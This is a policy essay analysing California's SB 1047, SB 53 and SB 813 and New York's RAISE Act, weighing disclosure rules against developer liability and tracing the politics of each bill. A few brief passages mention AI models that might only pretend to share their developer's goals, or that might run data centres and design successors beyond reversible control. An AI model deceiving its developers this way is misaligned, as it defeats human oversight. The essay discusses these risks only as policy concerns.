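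Energy companies did something similar with climate change. ExxonMobil's researchers forecast global warming with 63–83% accuracy, while the company told the public that such forecasts were speculative. The Working Group concluded that outsiders must be able to check what a company says about its own risks. It added that AI companies might not share the motives of tobacco or oil companies, and that many had already published safety plans.

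These cases are a good argument for forcing companies to reveal what they know, but they don't show that disclosure is enough. The tobacco warning was itself a weak disclosure rule. Lawsuits eventually exposed the companies' secrets, so the tobacco case also supports liability, even if liability worked decades late.

The Working Group's examples of successful regulation involve more than disclosure. Regulators evaluate the toxicity of pesticides and fine people who misuse them. Building codes specify the height of a stair. The federal government required seat belts in new cars in 1968, nine years after Volvo introduced the modern design, and they have since saved thousands of lives a year. In each case, the government set a minimum standard and the industry continued to thrive. These examples are a better precedent for the duties in SB 1047 than for a law that lets companies write their own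 duties.

### What did "trust, but verify" mean in practice?

The Working Group accepted that developers know more about their models than anyone else, but wanted outsiders to be able to check their claims. Developers were disclosing little at the time. In a 2024 transparency index, 14 large developers scored an average of 31% for disclosing how they reduced risks and 15% for disclosing the effects of their models once in use.

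Bommasani and colleagues recommended that companies disclose more in both areas, and about training data, security and testing before release. They wanted companies to explain how independent their outside testers were, including how long the testers had, who paid them and whether they could publish unfavorable results. Otherwise, a company could give a friendly contractor two days with a model and announce that independent experts had found no problems. The Working Group wanted much of this information to be public because journalists, academics and users often notice harm before an agency does.

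A company can disclose only what it knows, so the Working Group also wanted independent researchers to look for problems. There are thousands of them, they come from more varied backgrounds than a company's staff, and they don't depend on the company for their pay. But many companies' terms of service let them ban or even sue people who try to get around a model's safeguards, which a good safety test may involve. The Working Group therefore favored a safe harbor for researchers acting in the public interest. The safe harbor in SB 813, by contrast, would have protected the companies that make the models.

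The Working Group advised that mandatory and voluntary incident reporting start with a short, precise list of events and cover more later, because some earlier systems in other fields had collected so many reports that the important ones got lost. It also warned that people often fail to report even when the law requires it, as with bad reactions to vaccines.

It also suggested, less sensibly, that developers might be exempt from compulsory incident reports if they did enough testing before release and published a summary. The most informative incidents are those that the tests failed to predict, and this exemption would leave some of them unreported.

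The Working Group left open whether whistleblower protections should cover contractors, since wider coverage would improve accountability but cost companies more. It also cautioned against using ordinary measures of company size to decide whom to regulate, because small companies can build influential and risky models. SB 53 uses a revenue test, which fits poorly with that advice.

Bommasani and colleagues argued that companies were still so secretive that they could reveal much more with little or no downside. They were responding to the objection that disclosure exposes trade secrets or helps attackers. Companies can disclose what their rivals already know without giving them an advantage, and can describe a general risk without publishing instructions for exploiting it. This argument is convincing for most of what the Working Group wanted to know, but less so for detailed test results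 on weapons, which would be safer to give only to the government.

### Can transparency make liability work?

The Working Group called litigation "an inherently reactive and piecemeal process" and used the Morris worm as its example. That case is weak evidence about a bill like SB 1047, because the government prosecuted the man who wrote the worm, and nobody made the suppliers of insecure software pay for the damage. It therefore doesn't show whether the threat of liability would have led suppliers to fix their products sooner. If anything, punishing the attacker while the weaknesses remained is a reason to put some responsibility on developers.

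Bommasani and colleagues noted that when legislators fail to act, judges still apply tort, criminal and contract law. They expected public, independently checked information to help careful companies defend themselves in court and to leave companies with "suspect safety practices" more exposed to lawsuits. Their eight main principles included neither a new duty of care nor immunity for developers.

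Casper and colleagues linked records more closely to lawsuits. Companies' lawyers often advise employees not to write down dangers, because an opponent in a lawsuit can obtain the documents and show them to a jury. An engineer's email to a manager about a fault may become the victims' best evidence. A careful company that investigates risks can therefore look worse in court than a careless one that doesn't. Ramakrishnan later raised a similar worry about liability discouraging research into new risks.

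A documentation rule removes that advantage, because the careless company must investigate and keep records too. If the public and the courts can examine these records, each company has a reason to make sure its own show good practice. Casper and colleagues jokingly called this the "7D effect", short for "the Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangerous Deeds".

Compulsory records could change whether a company takes the $20 million precaution from earlier, which would reduce the expected harm by $50 million. Suppose the company could pay for the whole disaster, but the victims would have only a 30% chance of proving that its carelessness caused their loss. The company would then expect to pay $15 million for leaving the precaution out, so it would save money by doing so. If the records raised the victims' chance to 60%, the company would expect to pay $30 million, and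 the precaution would be cheaper. Records would not solve the separate problem of a company that couldn't pay the judgment.

One of the 15 goals was to let courts compare a defendant's documents with those of other developers. None of the seven jurisdictions that Casper and colleagues examined had met this goal as of February 2025. SB 1047, the vetoed liability bill, would have met it, so in this respect it fit their argument for gathering evidence better than SB 53 does, though a court hearing an ordinary negligence claim can still consider what other companies do.

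Disclosure could also weaken a lawsuit against a developer, who might publish a long, impressive framework and then present it in court as proof of care. The Working Group's condition that outsiders verify the information matters because, without it, a well-written framework could protect a company even if its engineering was poor.

### Was transparency meant to replace liability?

These sources offer little support for the claim that transparency is better than liability. Ball came closest, but he was comparing self-governance with "hard law" in general, not disclosure with negligence suits. The Working Group's complaint that litigation comes too late is a reason to supplement lawsuits, which the group expected to continue.

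The claim that transparency should come first has much more support. Kokotajlo made it directly, and Casper and colleagues argued for it most fully, although they meant a wider set of process rules than SB 53 contains. The Working Group and the 20 academics also wanted disclosure to provide evidence for later decisions, without committing to what those decisions should be.

Casper and colleagues are also the main source for the claim that transparency makes liability effective. The Working Group partly supports it, predicting that companies with poor practices would be more vulnerable in court. Neither had to choose between disclosure and a duty of care, and their reasoning would have supported a bill with both. The policy case therefore explains why someone would want SB 53's reporting rules much better than why they would want to leave out the rest of SB 1047.

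### Would disclosure become routine paperwork?

Companies might publish documents every year that nobody uses. Some scholars call this "transparency washing", meaning disclosure without any real change in behavior. The Working Group answered that the information should be public, and that governments should set clear standards for it and plan in advance how to use it. Casper and colleagues similarly wanted public access and comparison in court to keep the documents from being perfunctory.

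Kokotajlo expected public pressure to improve the documents over time. He thought that a safety case for GPT-4 could have been a single paragraph explaining that the model wasn't clever enough to cause a catastrophe. As models improved, people would ask harder questions, such as whether a model was only pretending to share its developer's goals. The company's publicity staff would then have to get answers from its researchers. He had heard people argue about these questions in OpenAI's cafeteria and wanted academics to be able to join in.

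This could work, but publicity staff will want a reassuring answer. Nathan Labenz, who hosted the podcast, supported the four proposals but doubted that companies would always follow them in good faith, and he wanted mandatory third-party testing. The Working Group had some evidence for that doubt. It noted that an earlier AI rule in New York had let companies decide whether it applied to them, and that compliance had suffered as a result.

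Labenz also worried that a company might get rid of employees likely to report it. Ball replied that perhaps 250 people at the leading companies mattered, and he was betting that many were honest and too valuable to lose. Kokotajlo agreed that whistleblower protection was not a complete solution, because a company could keep likely whistleblowers out of important decisions. The case for independent testing remains strong after both replies, because such testing doesn't rely on an employee risking a career.

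### What if companies set themselves low standards?

Ball and Kokotajlo's first proposal would require a company to announce a dangerous ability "as measured by the lab's own safety plan". A company with a very high threshold would therefore have less to announce. SB 53's frameworks have the same weakness.

The Working Group hoped transparency would lead to a "race to the top" on safety. If companies had to publish their safety measures and let others verify them, a company that did less than its rivals would attract attention, and customers or investors might object.

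But companies can compete on safety only if people can compare their commitments. One company may promise to stop when a model gives "significant" help to a weapons maker, and another when it gives "meaningful" help. A customer can't tell which promise is stricter, so the companies may compete on how responsible they sound. Common definitions and tests would solve this, and the Working Group wanted policymakers to develop them. Casper and colleagues proposed giving part of this work to government institutes that study risks and recommend good practice.

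A weak first law can also get in the way of a better one. In the Working Group's account of tobacco, federal rules preempted stronger action by the states. A company would prefer a light reporting law to a duty of care, and could later say that the government had already dealt with the problem. Legislators can write the first law to leave room for others by preserving the right to sue and letting officials update the requirements. Preserving lawsuits is easier to get right because it requires no new expertise.

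### Would the evidence arrive in time?

Incident reports can't prevent the first serious incident, which could be a catastrophe. Casper and colleagues made much the same complaint about policies that wait for proof, so their own proposal has to avoid this problem. They address it partly by asking for risk assessments and tests before release, when a company can still change its plans.

The Working Group likewise argued that there can be evidence of a danger before anyone dies from it. Nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do extensive harm. Models, simulations and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior can all give warning. Published results can also change minds quickly. Between the March 2025 draft and the final version in June, the Working Group added new evidence about biological weapons and loss of control, much of it from companies' own reports. In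 April, OpenAI wrote that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help creating known biological threats. In May, Anthropic added safeguards to a new model because it couldn't rule out that they were necessary.

Companies published those reports voluntarily, which is a good argument for requiring the same from everyone else. But the reports don't show that a legislature would act on them. Doctors had strong evidence against cigarettes in the 1950s, and Congress responded with only a one-line warning. The Working Group itself thought society had only a fraction of the time to deal with AI that it had taken to deal with seat belts.

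Kokotajlo's view implies that disclosure should come first only while mistakes can be reversed. He compared AI development to SpaceX, which can learn from the explosion of an empty test rocket but must take far more care with a crew on board. He thought learning from failures was right for models like GPT-4. Once a model could run its developer's data centers and design its own successors, however, a single mistake might be impossible to reverse. He wanted much stronger assurance before anyone used such a model, and a published document that no regulator has to approve can't provide it.

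The 20 academics suggested shortening the delay by having lawmakers agree in advance which evidence would lead to which response, as governments already do for some natural disasters and economic problems. If a test showed that a model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, for example, a stricter rule could take effect without another year of debate. People who disagree about when that will happen could still agree on what to do if it does. Without such an agreement, starting with transparency leaves stricter rules to a future legislature, which will face the same companies and many of the same objections.

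## What political pressure pushed liability out of the bills?

The reasons Newsom gave for vetoing SB 1047 on September 29, 2024 did not include liability. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous. He also criticized the bill for ignoring how people used a model, so a large model correcting spelling would have faced the same strict standards as one that made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

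His other objection was that the bill was not based on an empirical study of where AI capabilities were heading. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. He also called for "severe consequences for bad actors", without saying whether he meant careless developers or criminals who misuse models. The first reading would bring him close to endorsing liability, while the second would put him closer to Andrew Ng, who wanted lawmakers to regulate uses of AI.

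SB 53 did little about the first two complaints. It has the same computing threshold as SB 1047 and adds a revenue test, so its main duties depend on size even more than SB 1047's did. Those duties are also the same whether a model helps to run a hospital or corrects spelling. Ronak Daylami, speaking for the business lobby CalChamber, reminded legislators that Newsom had criticized regulation by size in his veto (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, transcript, July 16, 2025), but Newsom still signed SB 53.

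Newsom may have decided that the Working Group had supplied the missing evidence. He may also have cared less about which models a bill covered than about how much it demanded of developers. His veto message gives some support to the second explanation, because in it he called SB 1047's standards stringent and warned that the bill might curtail innovation. CalChamber (2024) thanked him for stopping a bill that it said would have "stifled AI innovation". But SB 1047's demands on developers included audits and a bar on risky releases as well as liability, and Newsom could have disliked any of them.

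### How did the Working Group shape the second bill?

Newsom announced his expert advisers on the day he vetoed SB 1047. He asked them for "workable guardrails" based on empirical analysis and promised to keep working with the legislature in its next session (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). Wiener later told Frazier and colleagues that the group included two opponents of the bill and one person more sympathetic to it.

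This gave Wiener a way to try again. Newsom had picked the experts himself, so he could hardly complain that a bill based on their report lacked evidence. He could have made that complaint about anything Wiener added from outside the report, such as a new duty of care, which the Working Group did not propose.

But the Working Group's report did not force Wiener to drop liability. MultiState was surprised by how closely the principles in the draft report resembled the final version of SB 1047. A legislator who wanted to keep the duty of care could have argued that disclosure and independent checks would help courts apply it. Wiener chose to propose only a transparency bill, which the report made easy to defend.

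While the experts were writing their report, Wiener kept SB 53 small. He told Frazier and colleagues that he had started with the two least controversial parts of SB 1047, the whistleblower protections and CalCompute, the public computing cluster. MultiState reported some disappointment among AI safety supporters that the bill had no reporting or auditing rules. Wiener had said he would consider adding more once the report came out. When he announced the additions in July, he wrote "No liability" at the end of one of his social media messages.

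A week later he described the bill to the Assembly's privacy committee in almost the same terms. "This is a transparency Bill, not a liability Bill," he said, according to CalMatters. He also told the committee that, given the veto, he needed to make sure the governor's administration would support it.

### What did Wiener mean by "That didn't fly"?

Wiener explained the change most plainly in October 2025, after Newsom had signed SB 53. He told Frazier and colleagues that under SB 1047, a developer that skipped safety testing would have been exposed to liability if something bad happened. He said the next bill was a transparency law because that approach "didn't fly," and he did not claim that transparency was the better policy.

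Wiener didn't say who had rejected liability. The legislature had passed SB 1047, so he presumably meant the governor, but he also connected liability with the industry's anger. In *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* (Zeff, 2025), an interview published that September, he said that some large AI companies did not support SB 53 but were not "at war" with it as they had been with SB 1047. This didn't surprise him, because the earlier bill was "more of a liability bill". His message to Newsom was that the governor had "laid out a path" and that Wiener had followed it.

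The pressure doesn't seem to have come from the public. Wiener said that polls, including some run jointly by supporters and opponents, showed nearly 80% of Californians in favor of SB 1047, with even higher support among technology workers. Frazier doubted that such polls mean much, and compared them to asking people whether quasars will end the world. He had a point that most people know little about AI bills, but even shallow support of that size makes it unlikely that voters were demanding a bill without liability.

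The scale of the fight over SB 1047 surprised Wiener. In 2023 he published an outline of the bill and sent it to investors and technology executives, but hardly anyone replied. He then sent a draft to several people who later opposed the bill, and some of them said it looked reasonable. The bill attracted little attention for about three months after he introduced it in 2024. Then a few social media users with large followings who favored faster AI development attacked it, and the argument spread. Wiener thought that by the end both supporters and opponents were describing a much bigger bill than the one he had written.

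In an article a year after the veto, Zeff still described SB 1047 as making companies liable for "any harms" their models caused, although the bill's duty of care covered only catastrophic harm and a careful developer could not have breached it. Zeff also recalled a "Veto Party" in San Francisco's AI scene, where one guest was thankful that AI was "still legal". The guest may have been joking, but the word "liability" had come to suggest far more than a negligence standard. That gave Wiener a reason to leave liability out of SB 53 and to emphasize that he had.

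### Who negotiated the final text of SB 53?

Before SB 53 became weaker, the Assembly's privacy committee made it stricter. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that on July 16 the committee added yearly audits despite objections from technology companies. Daylami told the committee that developers understood the technology best, so an industry of outside auditors would not make anyone safer. She added that New York's legislature had passed RAISE without an audit requirement.

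Even members who voted for the bill that day expected it to change. Jacqui Irwin, who had not voted for SB 1047, supported SB 53 but advised Wiener to spend the next two months settling differences with its opponents and to study the governor's message so that Newsom could support the bill. By late August, Wiener was negotiating with technology groups and trying to win Newsom's signature, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025).

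Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told the committee on September 11 that the final amendments came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and other stakeholders, according to the hearing transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). In a statement that the Office of the Governor of California (2025) published when Newsom signed the bill, Wiener thanked him for "working with us to refine the legislation".

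Wiener had dropped the duty of care before the summer's negotiations began, so the July text already contained no liability provision. The amendments then removed the audits and cut the maximum penalty to $1 million. Wiener may have expected to lose the duty of care anyway. Since the negotiations removed even audits that would not start until 2030, a duty of care backed by damages would probably have had little chance.

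That comparison is imperfect because an audit costs a developer money every year, while liability costs it little unless there is a disaster or a lawsuit. A company confident in its own safety work might therefore prefer liability, and one company asked for something close to that in 2024.

### Where did the AI companies stand?

Anthropic had wanted SB 1047 to rely more on liability and less on early enforcement. Wiener told Zeff that Anthropic never formally supported the bill but spoke well of parts of it. In September 2025, Anthropic endorsed SB 53.

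In its letter of support for SB 53, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed in its September analysis, Anthropic praised disclosure over the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts" and did not complain about liability. It said that the bill would formalize what it and its main rivals already did, and that without a law, competition might lead developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. In both 2024 and 2025, Anthropic objected most to the state telling developers how to be safe before anything had gone wrong. Its support for SB 53 is therefore poor evidence that liability had to be removed.

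Other developers were less supportive. Meta's spokesman told Zeff that SB 53 was a step toward regulation that balances safety and innovation, but could be better. OpenAI wrote to Newsom arguing that AI companies should have to comply only with federal standards. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz suggested that some California bills might violate the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that prevents states from unfairly limiting interstate trade. The last two objections have little to do with liability and would apply to almost any state law on frontier AI.

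In September, the trade associations CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association still opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it further. They called a $1 million penalty excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation. They also repeated Newsom's objection about size, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as proof that a small company can build a powerful model.

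Leaving out liability won few endorsements from industry, but it quieted the opposition. In July the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said the line of opponents was shorter than the year before. In September its vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked why the large platforms had taken no position, and Wiener replied that he couldn't speak for them. A governor who worries about driving away technology companies will find it much easier to sign a bill they merely dislike than one they are campaigning against.

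### Did the threat of a federal ban change the bills?

In the first half of 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Zeff (2025) wrote in *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports* that the proposal briefly put both SB 53 and RAISE in jeopardy. In early July, after a last-minute compromise failed, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

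The proposed federal moratorium was a poor reason to prefer transparency to liability. MultiState described it as largely blocking states from enforcing AI-specific rules, which would have included both a duty to publish a safety framework and a statutory duty of care. Ordinary negligence suits would probably have continued, because they rest on general law. New York's legislators also passed RAISE in June, while the Senate was still considering the moratorium, so they did not weaken their bill in response to it.

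The Working Group's report explains the timing of Wiener's amendments better than the Senate vote does, though the vote may also have affected it. Wiener told the July hearing that he had been waiting for the Working Group, and that he had circulated an outline very soon after its report came out in June. He announced the amendments about a week after the Senate vote, when his colleagues no longer had to wonder whether Congress was about to make the bill pointless. He mainly used the vote to argue that California had all the more reason to go ahead, since Congress was doing "literally nothing" about AI and had tried to stop the states from acting.

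The late start left little time for review or negotiation. Irwin complained that the committee had had roughly a week to digest the new material, and its staff had written a 53-page analysis. The legislature would adjourn in mid-September, so Wiener had two months to satisfy the opponents and the governor. That put him in a weak position to hold out for audits or high penalties.

### How did Hochul get the RAISE Act rewritten?

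In New York the pressure came after the legislature had voted. Opponents asked Governor Hochul to reject RAISE as passed, and in its June letter the trade association NetChoice objected to liability more directly than Newsom had in his veto message. Hochul did not act until December, so industry groups had six months to make their case.

After Newsom signed SB 53 in September, Hochul no longer had to choose between accepting RAISE, vetoing it and drafting a replacement herself. She could propose a text that another large state had already adopted. She reportedly threatened to do that or to veto the bill, and the legislature could have overridden a veto only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Bores and Gounardes accepted most of California's wording and kept a few stricter terms.

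California's compromise had now weakened New York's bill. In July, Daylami had similarly cited the lack of audits in New York's bill against SB 53. Supporters had hoped that two large states would create a national standard, but each state's omissions also became an argument for cutting the same provisions from the other's bill.

Bores came under personal pressure too. In November, Leading the Future, a political spending group backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, chose him as its first target and promised to spend heavily against his run for Congress. The legislature had already voted on RAISE, but other politicians could see that sponsoring such a bill might bring similar spending against them. It is unclear whether the campaign influenced Hochul. Wiener told Zeff that such groups had never really affected his approach to policy, although some had spent millions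 trying to defeat him.

On December 11, about a week before Hochul signed RAISE, President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so he told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge such laws in court, and he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI rules the administration considered too burdensome. He also asked the Commerce Department to look for laws that might unconstitutionally force AI developers to disclose information. Transparency laws were therefore at risk too, so the order gave Hochul a better reason to match California than to choose disclosure over a duty of care. By matching California, New York would avoid having to defend an unusual law alone.

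Wiener had already faced the argument that disclosure laws violate free speech. The Supreme Court lets governments require businesses to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell, and Rozenshtein asked him on Frazier and colleagues' podcast whether a company might claim that SB 53 goes further. As a San Francisco official, Wiener had written a law requiring health warnings on advertisements for sugary drinks, which the city had to repeal because it was losing in court. He said that courts had rejected a similar challenge to his state law on corporate carbon emissions. Rozenshtein suggested that SB 53 might be easier to defend than a bill that told companies what to say about their risks, because it mostly makes them report what they have already done.

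### Why are the final texts weak evidence of what researchers wanted?

Politicians decided what the bills contained. Wiener left liability out of SB 53, Newsom's administration took part in the negotiations that narrowed it further, and Hochul insisted on the rewrite of RAISE. Researchers had some influence over the drafts. Wiener said that SB 1047 grew out of dinners with startup founders and people from AI companies who were worried about safety, and in July 2025 he invited academics to comment on SB 53. But Hinton and Bengio endorsed SB 53 on the day Wiener announced the new text, which already left out liability. They could support that bill, stay silent, or hold out for a stronger one, even though Newsom had vetoed SB 1047.

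Their endorsements show that they thought SB 53 was better than no law, but not whether they preferred it to SB 1047 or regretted losing the duty of care. Both critics and supporters of SB 1047 backed SB 53. Dean Ball, who had criticized SB 1047, told Zeff that SB 53 was a "victory for reasonable voices". Daniel Kokotajlo had supported SB 1047, and his AI Futures Project registered its support for SB 53.

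Even that list may be out of date. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned in September that some groups might not have had time to revise their positions, because the latest amendments had come out only the week before.

Some supporters did mention what could pass. Soon after the veto, Ball and Kokotajlo wrote that transparency rules were more likely than others to win wide support, though they also favored them for policy reasons. Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, told the July hearing that he knew "a good technical compromise" when he saw one. He meant that the bill achieved what was needed with the least burden, not that he had accepted less than he wanted.

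Nathan Calvin, who had worked for sponsors of both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Zeff that making companies explain their safety measures was "a bare minimum, reasonable step". A year earlier, the four professors had used "bare minimum" to describe SB 1047, which included audits, penalties and a duty of care. Calvin may have lowered his standard, or he may have been describing SB 53 in the way most likely to get it passed.

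## Did the researchers stop supporting liability?

Researchers could support SB 53 without giving up on liability, because the act leaves victims free to sue for negligence. SB 813, another 2025 California bill, would in its original form have blocked many of those lawsuits. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Lessig signed a letter supporting SB 813 on April 17, 2025, eight months after they defended SB 1047. In November, Bengio suggested that AI developers carry liability insurance, which they would need only if people could sue them.

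### How would SB 813 have protected a certified company?

Senator Jerry McNerney's bill offered AI companies a safe harbor in return for letting a private standards body check their safety. The researchers signed their letter while the March 26 version was current. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing on April 29, that version would have worked like this:

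1. A private organization would apply to the attorney general to become a standards body, which the bill called a "multistakeholder regulatory organization". Its plan would explain how it meant to audit AI models, deal with dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, collect incident reports from developers, and protect whistleblowers.
2. The attorney general would judge the plan, the expertise of the staff and their independence from the AI industry, and could then approve the organization for three years.
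3. A developer could volunteer for an audit. The standards body would certify it for exercising "heightened care" and following best practices to prevent injuries and property damage.
4. If the AI model or application later hurt someone who sued, the defendant would have a complete defense as long as the certificate was valid at the time of the injury. The only exception was for intentional misconduct.
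5. The standards body would withdraw certificates from models that stopped meeting its requirements. The attorney general could revoke the body's own approval if, for example, it lost its independence or a model it had certified caused significant harm.

Lawyers call the protection in the fourth step an affirmative defense, meaning the defendant wins even if the victim proves the defendant was careless. The law firm Pillsbury called this protection a "certification shield".

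SB 813 covered AI models and applications of every kind and injuries of every size. It would have taken away claims that victims already had, including ordinary ones about car accidents. SB 1047 would have added a duty about catastrophes to existing law, and SB 53 neither adds nor removes liability. Signing on to SB 813 is therefore better evidence that a researcher changed their mind about liability than endorsing SB 53.

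But unlike SB 53, SB 813 would also have had an outsider write the safety standard and check whether the company met it, though only if the company volunteered.

A company's reasons to volunteer for certification would have depended partly on how much it feared lawsuits. Suppose a standards body required the $20 million precaution from earlier. A developer that expected to pay $15 million in damages without the precaution would lose money by getting certified, unless the certificate also won it customers. A developer that expected to pay $30 million would save $10 million. Legal protection attracts companies only if they would face a real threat of lawsuits without it, so even supporters of SB 813 had a reason to want strong liability for uncertified developers.

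### What did the April letter say about lawsuits?

The bill's sponsor, Fathom (2025), published the letter, which has 21 signatories. Besides the four professors, they include Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, who had signed the academics' letter for SB 1047. The signatories argued that AI was changing too quickly for traditional government agencies. They said independent experts could revise safety standards as the technology developed, and that public standards would make the industry more transparent.

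The signatories mentioned liability once, when they wrote that developers who joined the voluntary system would receive benefits, "including certain legal protections under state law". That was a mild description of the March text, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee described as near total immunity from claims for injury and property damage. The signatories did not explain why the protection was worth giving or what would happen to victims who could no longer sue.

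This is hard to reconcile with the academics' letter for SB 1047, which some of them signed in 2024. In it, they argued that whoever was best placed to prevent a disaster should bear its cost. Under the March version of SB 813, a person injured in an accident involving a certified model would often have borne the cost, even if the developer could easily have prevented the accident.

The letter's wording may reflect the mix of people who signed it, including Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, whom Decoded described as an early and outspoken critic of SB 1047. A letter that both Hammond and Bengio could sign was unlikely to say much about the question that had divided them. The signatories wrote that many of them thought "more has to be done" but that they might disagree about which policies to adopt.

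Russell had earlier shown little sympathy for companies that found regulation too demanding. Insurance Journal (2023) reported in October 2023 that some companies complained of compliance costs and "disproportionate liability risks". Russell called the claim that regulation stifles innovation "ridiculous" and said that sandwich shops faced more regulation than AI companies. SB 813 would have relieved certified companies of the liability they complained about, but it would also have required them to accept outside inspection.

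### Why did the Senate Judiciary Committee object to immunity?

The committee warned that immunity would leave injured people without compensation and give companies less reason to be careful.

The analysis gave the example of a company that buys a certified AI application for its fleet of self-driving cars. The company notices serious safety problems but sends the cars out anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. Under the March text, the pedestrian's family could not have held the developer or the company liable, because the shield protected everyone who used the certified application. The standards body might have lost its approval, but that would not have helped the family.

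The exception for intentional misconduct could also have discouraged companies from investigating risks. A company that investigated a risk and released the product anyway might seem to have acted intentionally, while one that never investigated would be safe from liability. Casper and colleagues had noticed a similar problem with company records in ordinary lawsuits, but a careless company can still lose those.

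Certification might have made up for some of this if the standards were high and the inspectors kept checking. Suppose a developer's engineers discover a flaw that would cost $5 million to fix, and fixing it would reduce the expected harm by $20 million. If victims would have a 60% chance of winning in court, an uncertified developer would expect to pay $12 million for ignoring the flaw, so it would make the fix. A developer that had already been certified would expect to pay nothing unless the standards body discovered the flaw and withdrew the certificate before anyone was hurt.

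The committee doubted that the standards bodies would be so vigilant. The bodies would compete for clients, and a developer could choose the most lenient one. Each body would audit its own independence. The attorney general could not modify a body's plan and had to approve at least one applicant. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, thought only a handful of organizations were qualified to apply and counted itself among them, so it stood to gain a role under the bill.

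The analysis contrasted SB 813 with SB 1047, which would have set a minimum for safety. Under SB 813, a developer would do just enough to keep its certificate, so the standard would become a maximum. The committee was more favorable to certification without immunity, suggesting that the trust of customers and government buyers could be enough reward for getting certified.

Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents lawyers who sue on behalf of injured people, objected that courts could already consider whether a company had followed a good safety standard. A certified developer could therefore use its certificate as evidence without needing immunity. The group also argued that if the standard was bad, the victim should be able to show that.

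A coalition of technology and children's groups gave the example of an armed AI drone that accidentally shoots down a passenger plane. The model's developer would have escaped liability if a private body had certified the model and the developer had not meant to destroy the plane.

The committee and the coalition had a stronger case about ordinary accidents than about the largest disasters. A car company can usually pay for the death of one pedestrian, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it a good reason to be careful. A developer facing a $10 billion claim may be unable to pay most of it, so immunity would remove less deterrence and an inspection beforehand would be worth more. McNerney's bill applied the same immunity to ordinary accidents and catastrophes. Immunity for catastrophes alone would have been easier to defend as safety policy, although their victims would have recovered even less.

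Business groups opposed the bill too, even though it would have protected many of their members. TechNet thought industry would have too little say in the standards, and the California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" were unclear.

### What happened to the legal protection?

At the April hearing, McNerney agreed to weaken the shield. Instead of a complete defense, a certified developer would have received a "rebuttable presumption" of due care. A court would have assumed that the developer had been careful, but the victim could have overcome that presumption with evidence. The engineers' warnings about the $5 million flaw would have been good evidence. The presumption applied only to the developer, so the owner of the self-driving fleet would have lost its protection.

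The weaker version would have made little difference to most negligence cases, because the victim already has to prove that the defendant was careless. It passed the committee 10 to 0, with Wiener voting in favor. But the bill stalled on May 23, when the Senate's appropriations committee held it (Plural Policy, 2025).

When McNerney revived the bill in January 2026, it no longer included even the presumption and gave certified companies no special protection in court. The new version created a state commission to approve "independent verification organizations". The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) still listed 21 individuals in support, the same number that had signed the April letter. That might suggest the researchers cared more about outside verification than about immunity.

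However, the list may have been out of date. It still named Consumer Attorneys of California as an opponent, although the bill no longer contained the immunity the group objected to. The same analysis also estimated what the deleted presumption would cost the courts. By July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's hearing analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), counted only "4 Academics" in support and did not name them.

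The July committee added a sentence about lawsuits, which remained in the final act that Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. In the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the sentence applies to any lawsuit claiming that developing, modifying or using an AI model caused harm. The fact that an auditor has examined the model under a standard identified through the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

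| Version of SB 813 | Effect of certification or an audit on a negligence suit |
|---|---|
| March 2025, which the researchers endorsed | Complete defense, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Court presumes that the developer took due care, but the victim can prove otherwise |
| January 2026 | No special effect |
| September 2026, as signed | Court may consider the audit, but it does not decide the case |

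The signed act therefore contains no safe harbor. Its rule of evidence resembles what Consumer Attorneys of California had said courts could do anyway. Although the bill began by taking lawsuits away, this rule is almost the same as the one in SB 1047, the liability bill Newsom had vetoed. Under SB 1047, a court would have treated the quality of a developer's safety protocol as "relevant but not conclusive". The signed act does not include SB 1047's duty of care.

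*California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), a law firm's article on Mondaq, finds the exact meaning of the phrase unclear but suggests that courts may count an audit in a company's favor. An audit could also hurt the company. If the auditor found the $5 million flaw and the developer ignored the report, the victim's lawyer would want to show it to the jury.

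Under the act, failure to follow a standard doesn't by itself create liability. Companies also don't have to hire an auditor, although the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests they do. A state agency must set criteria for auditors who want the official designation. Those auditors may accept payment from the companies they assess, as long as the amount doesn't depend on the result. That rule partly addresses the committee's worry about lenient inspectors, but a developer can still choose its auditor and switch to another next time.

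In 2024, Bengio warned against letting AI companies "grade their own homework". SB 813 as signed gives them a better way to get an outside evaluation but does not require one.

### What did Bengio say about compulsory insurance?

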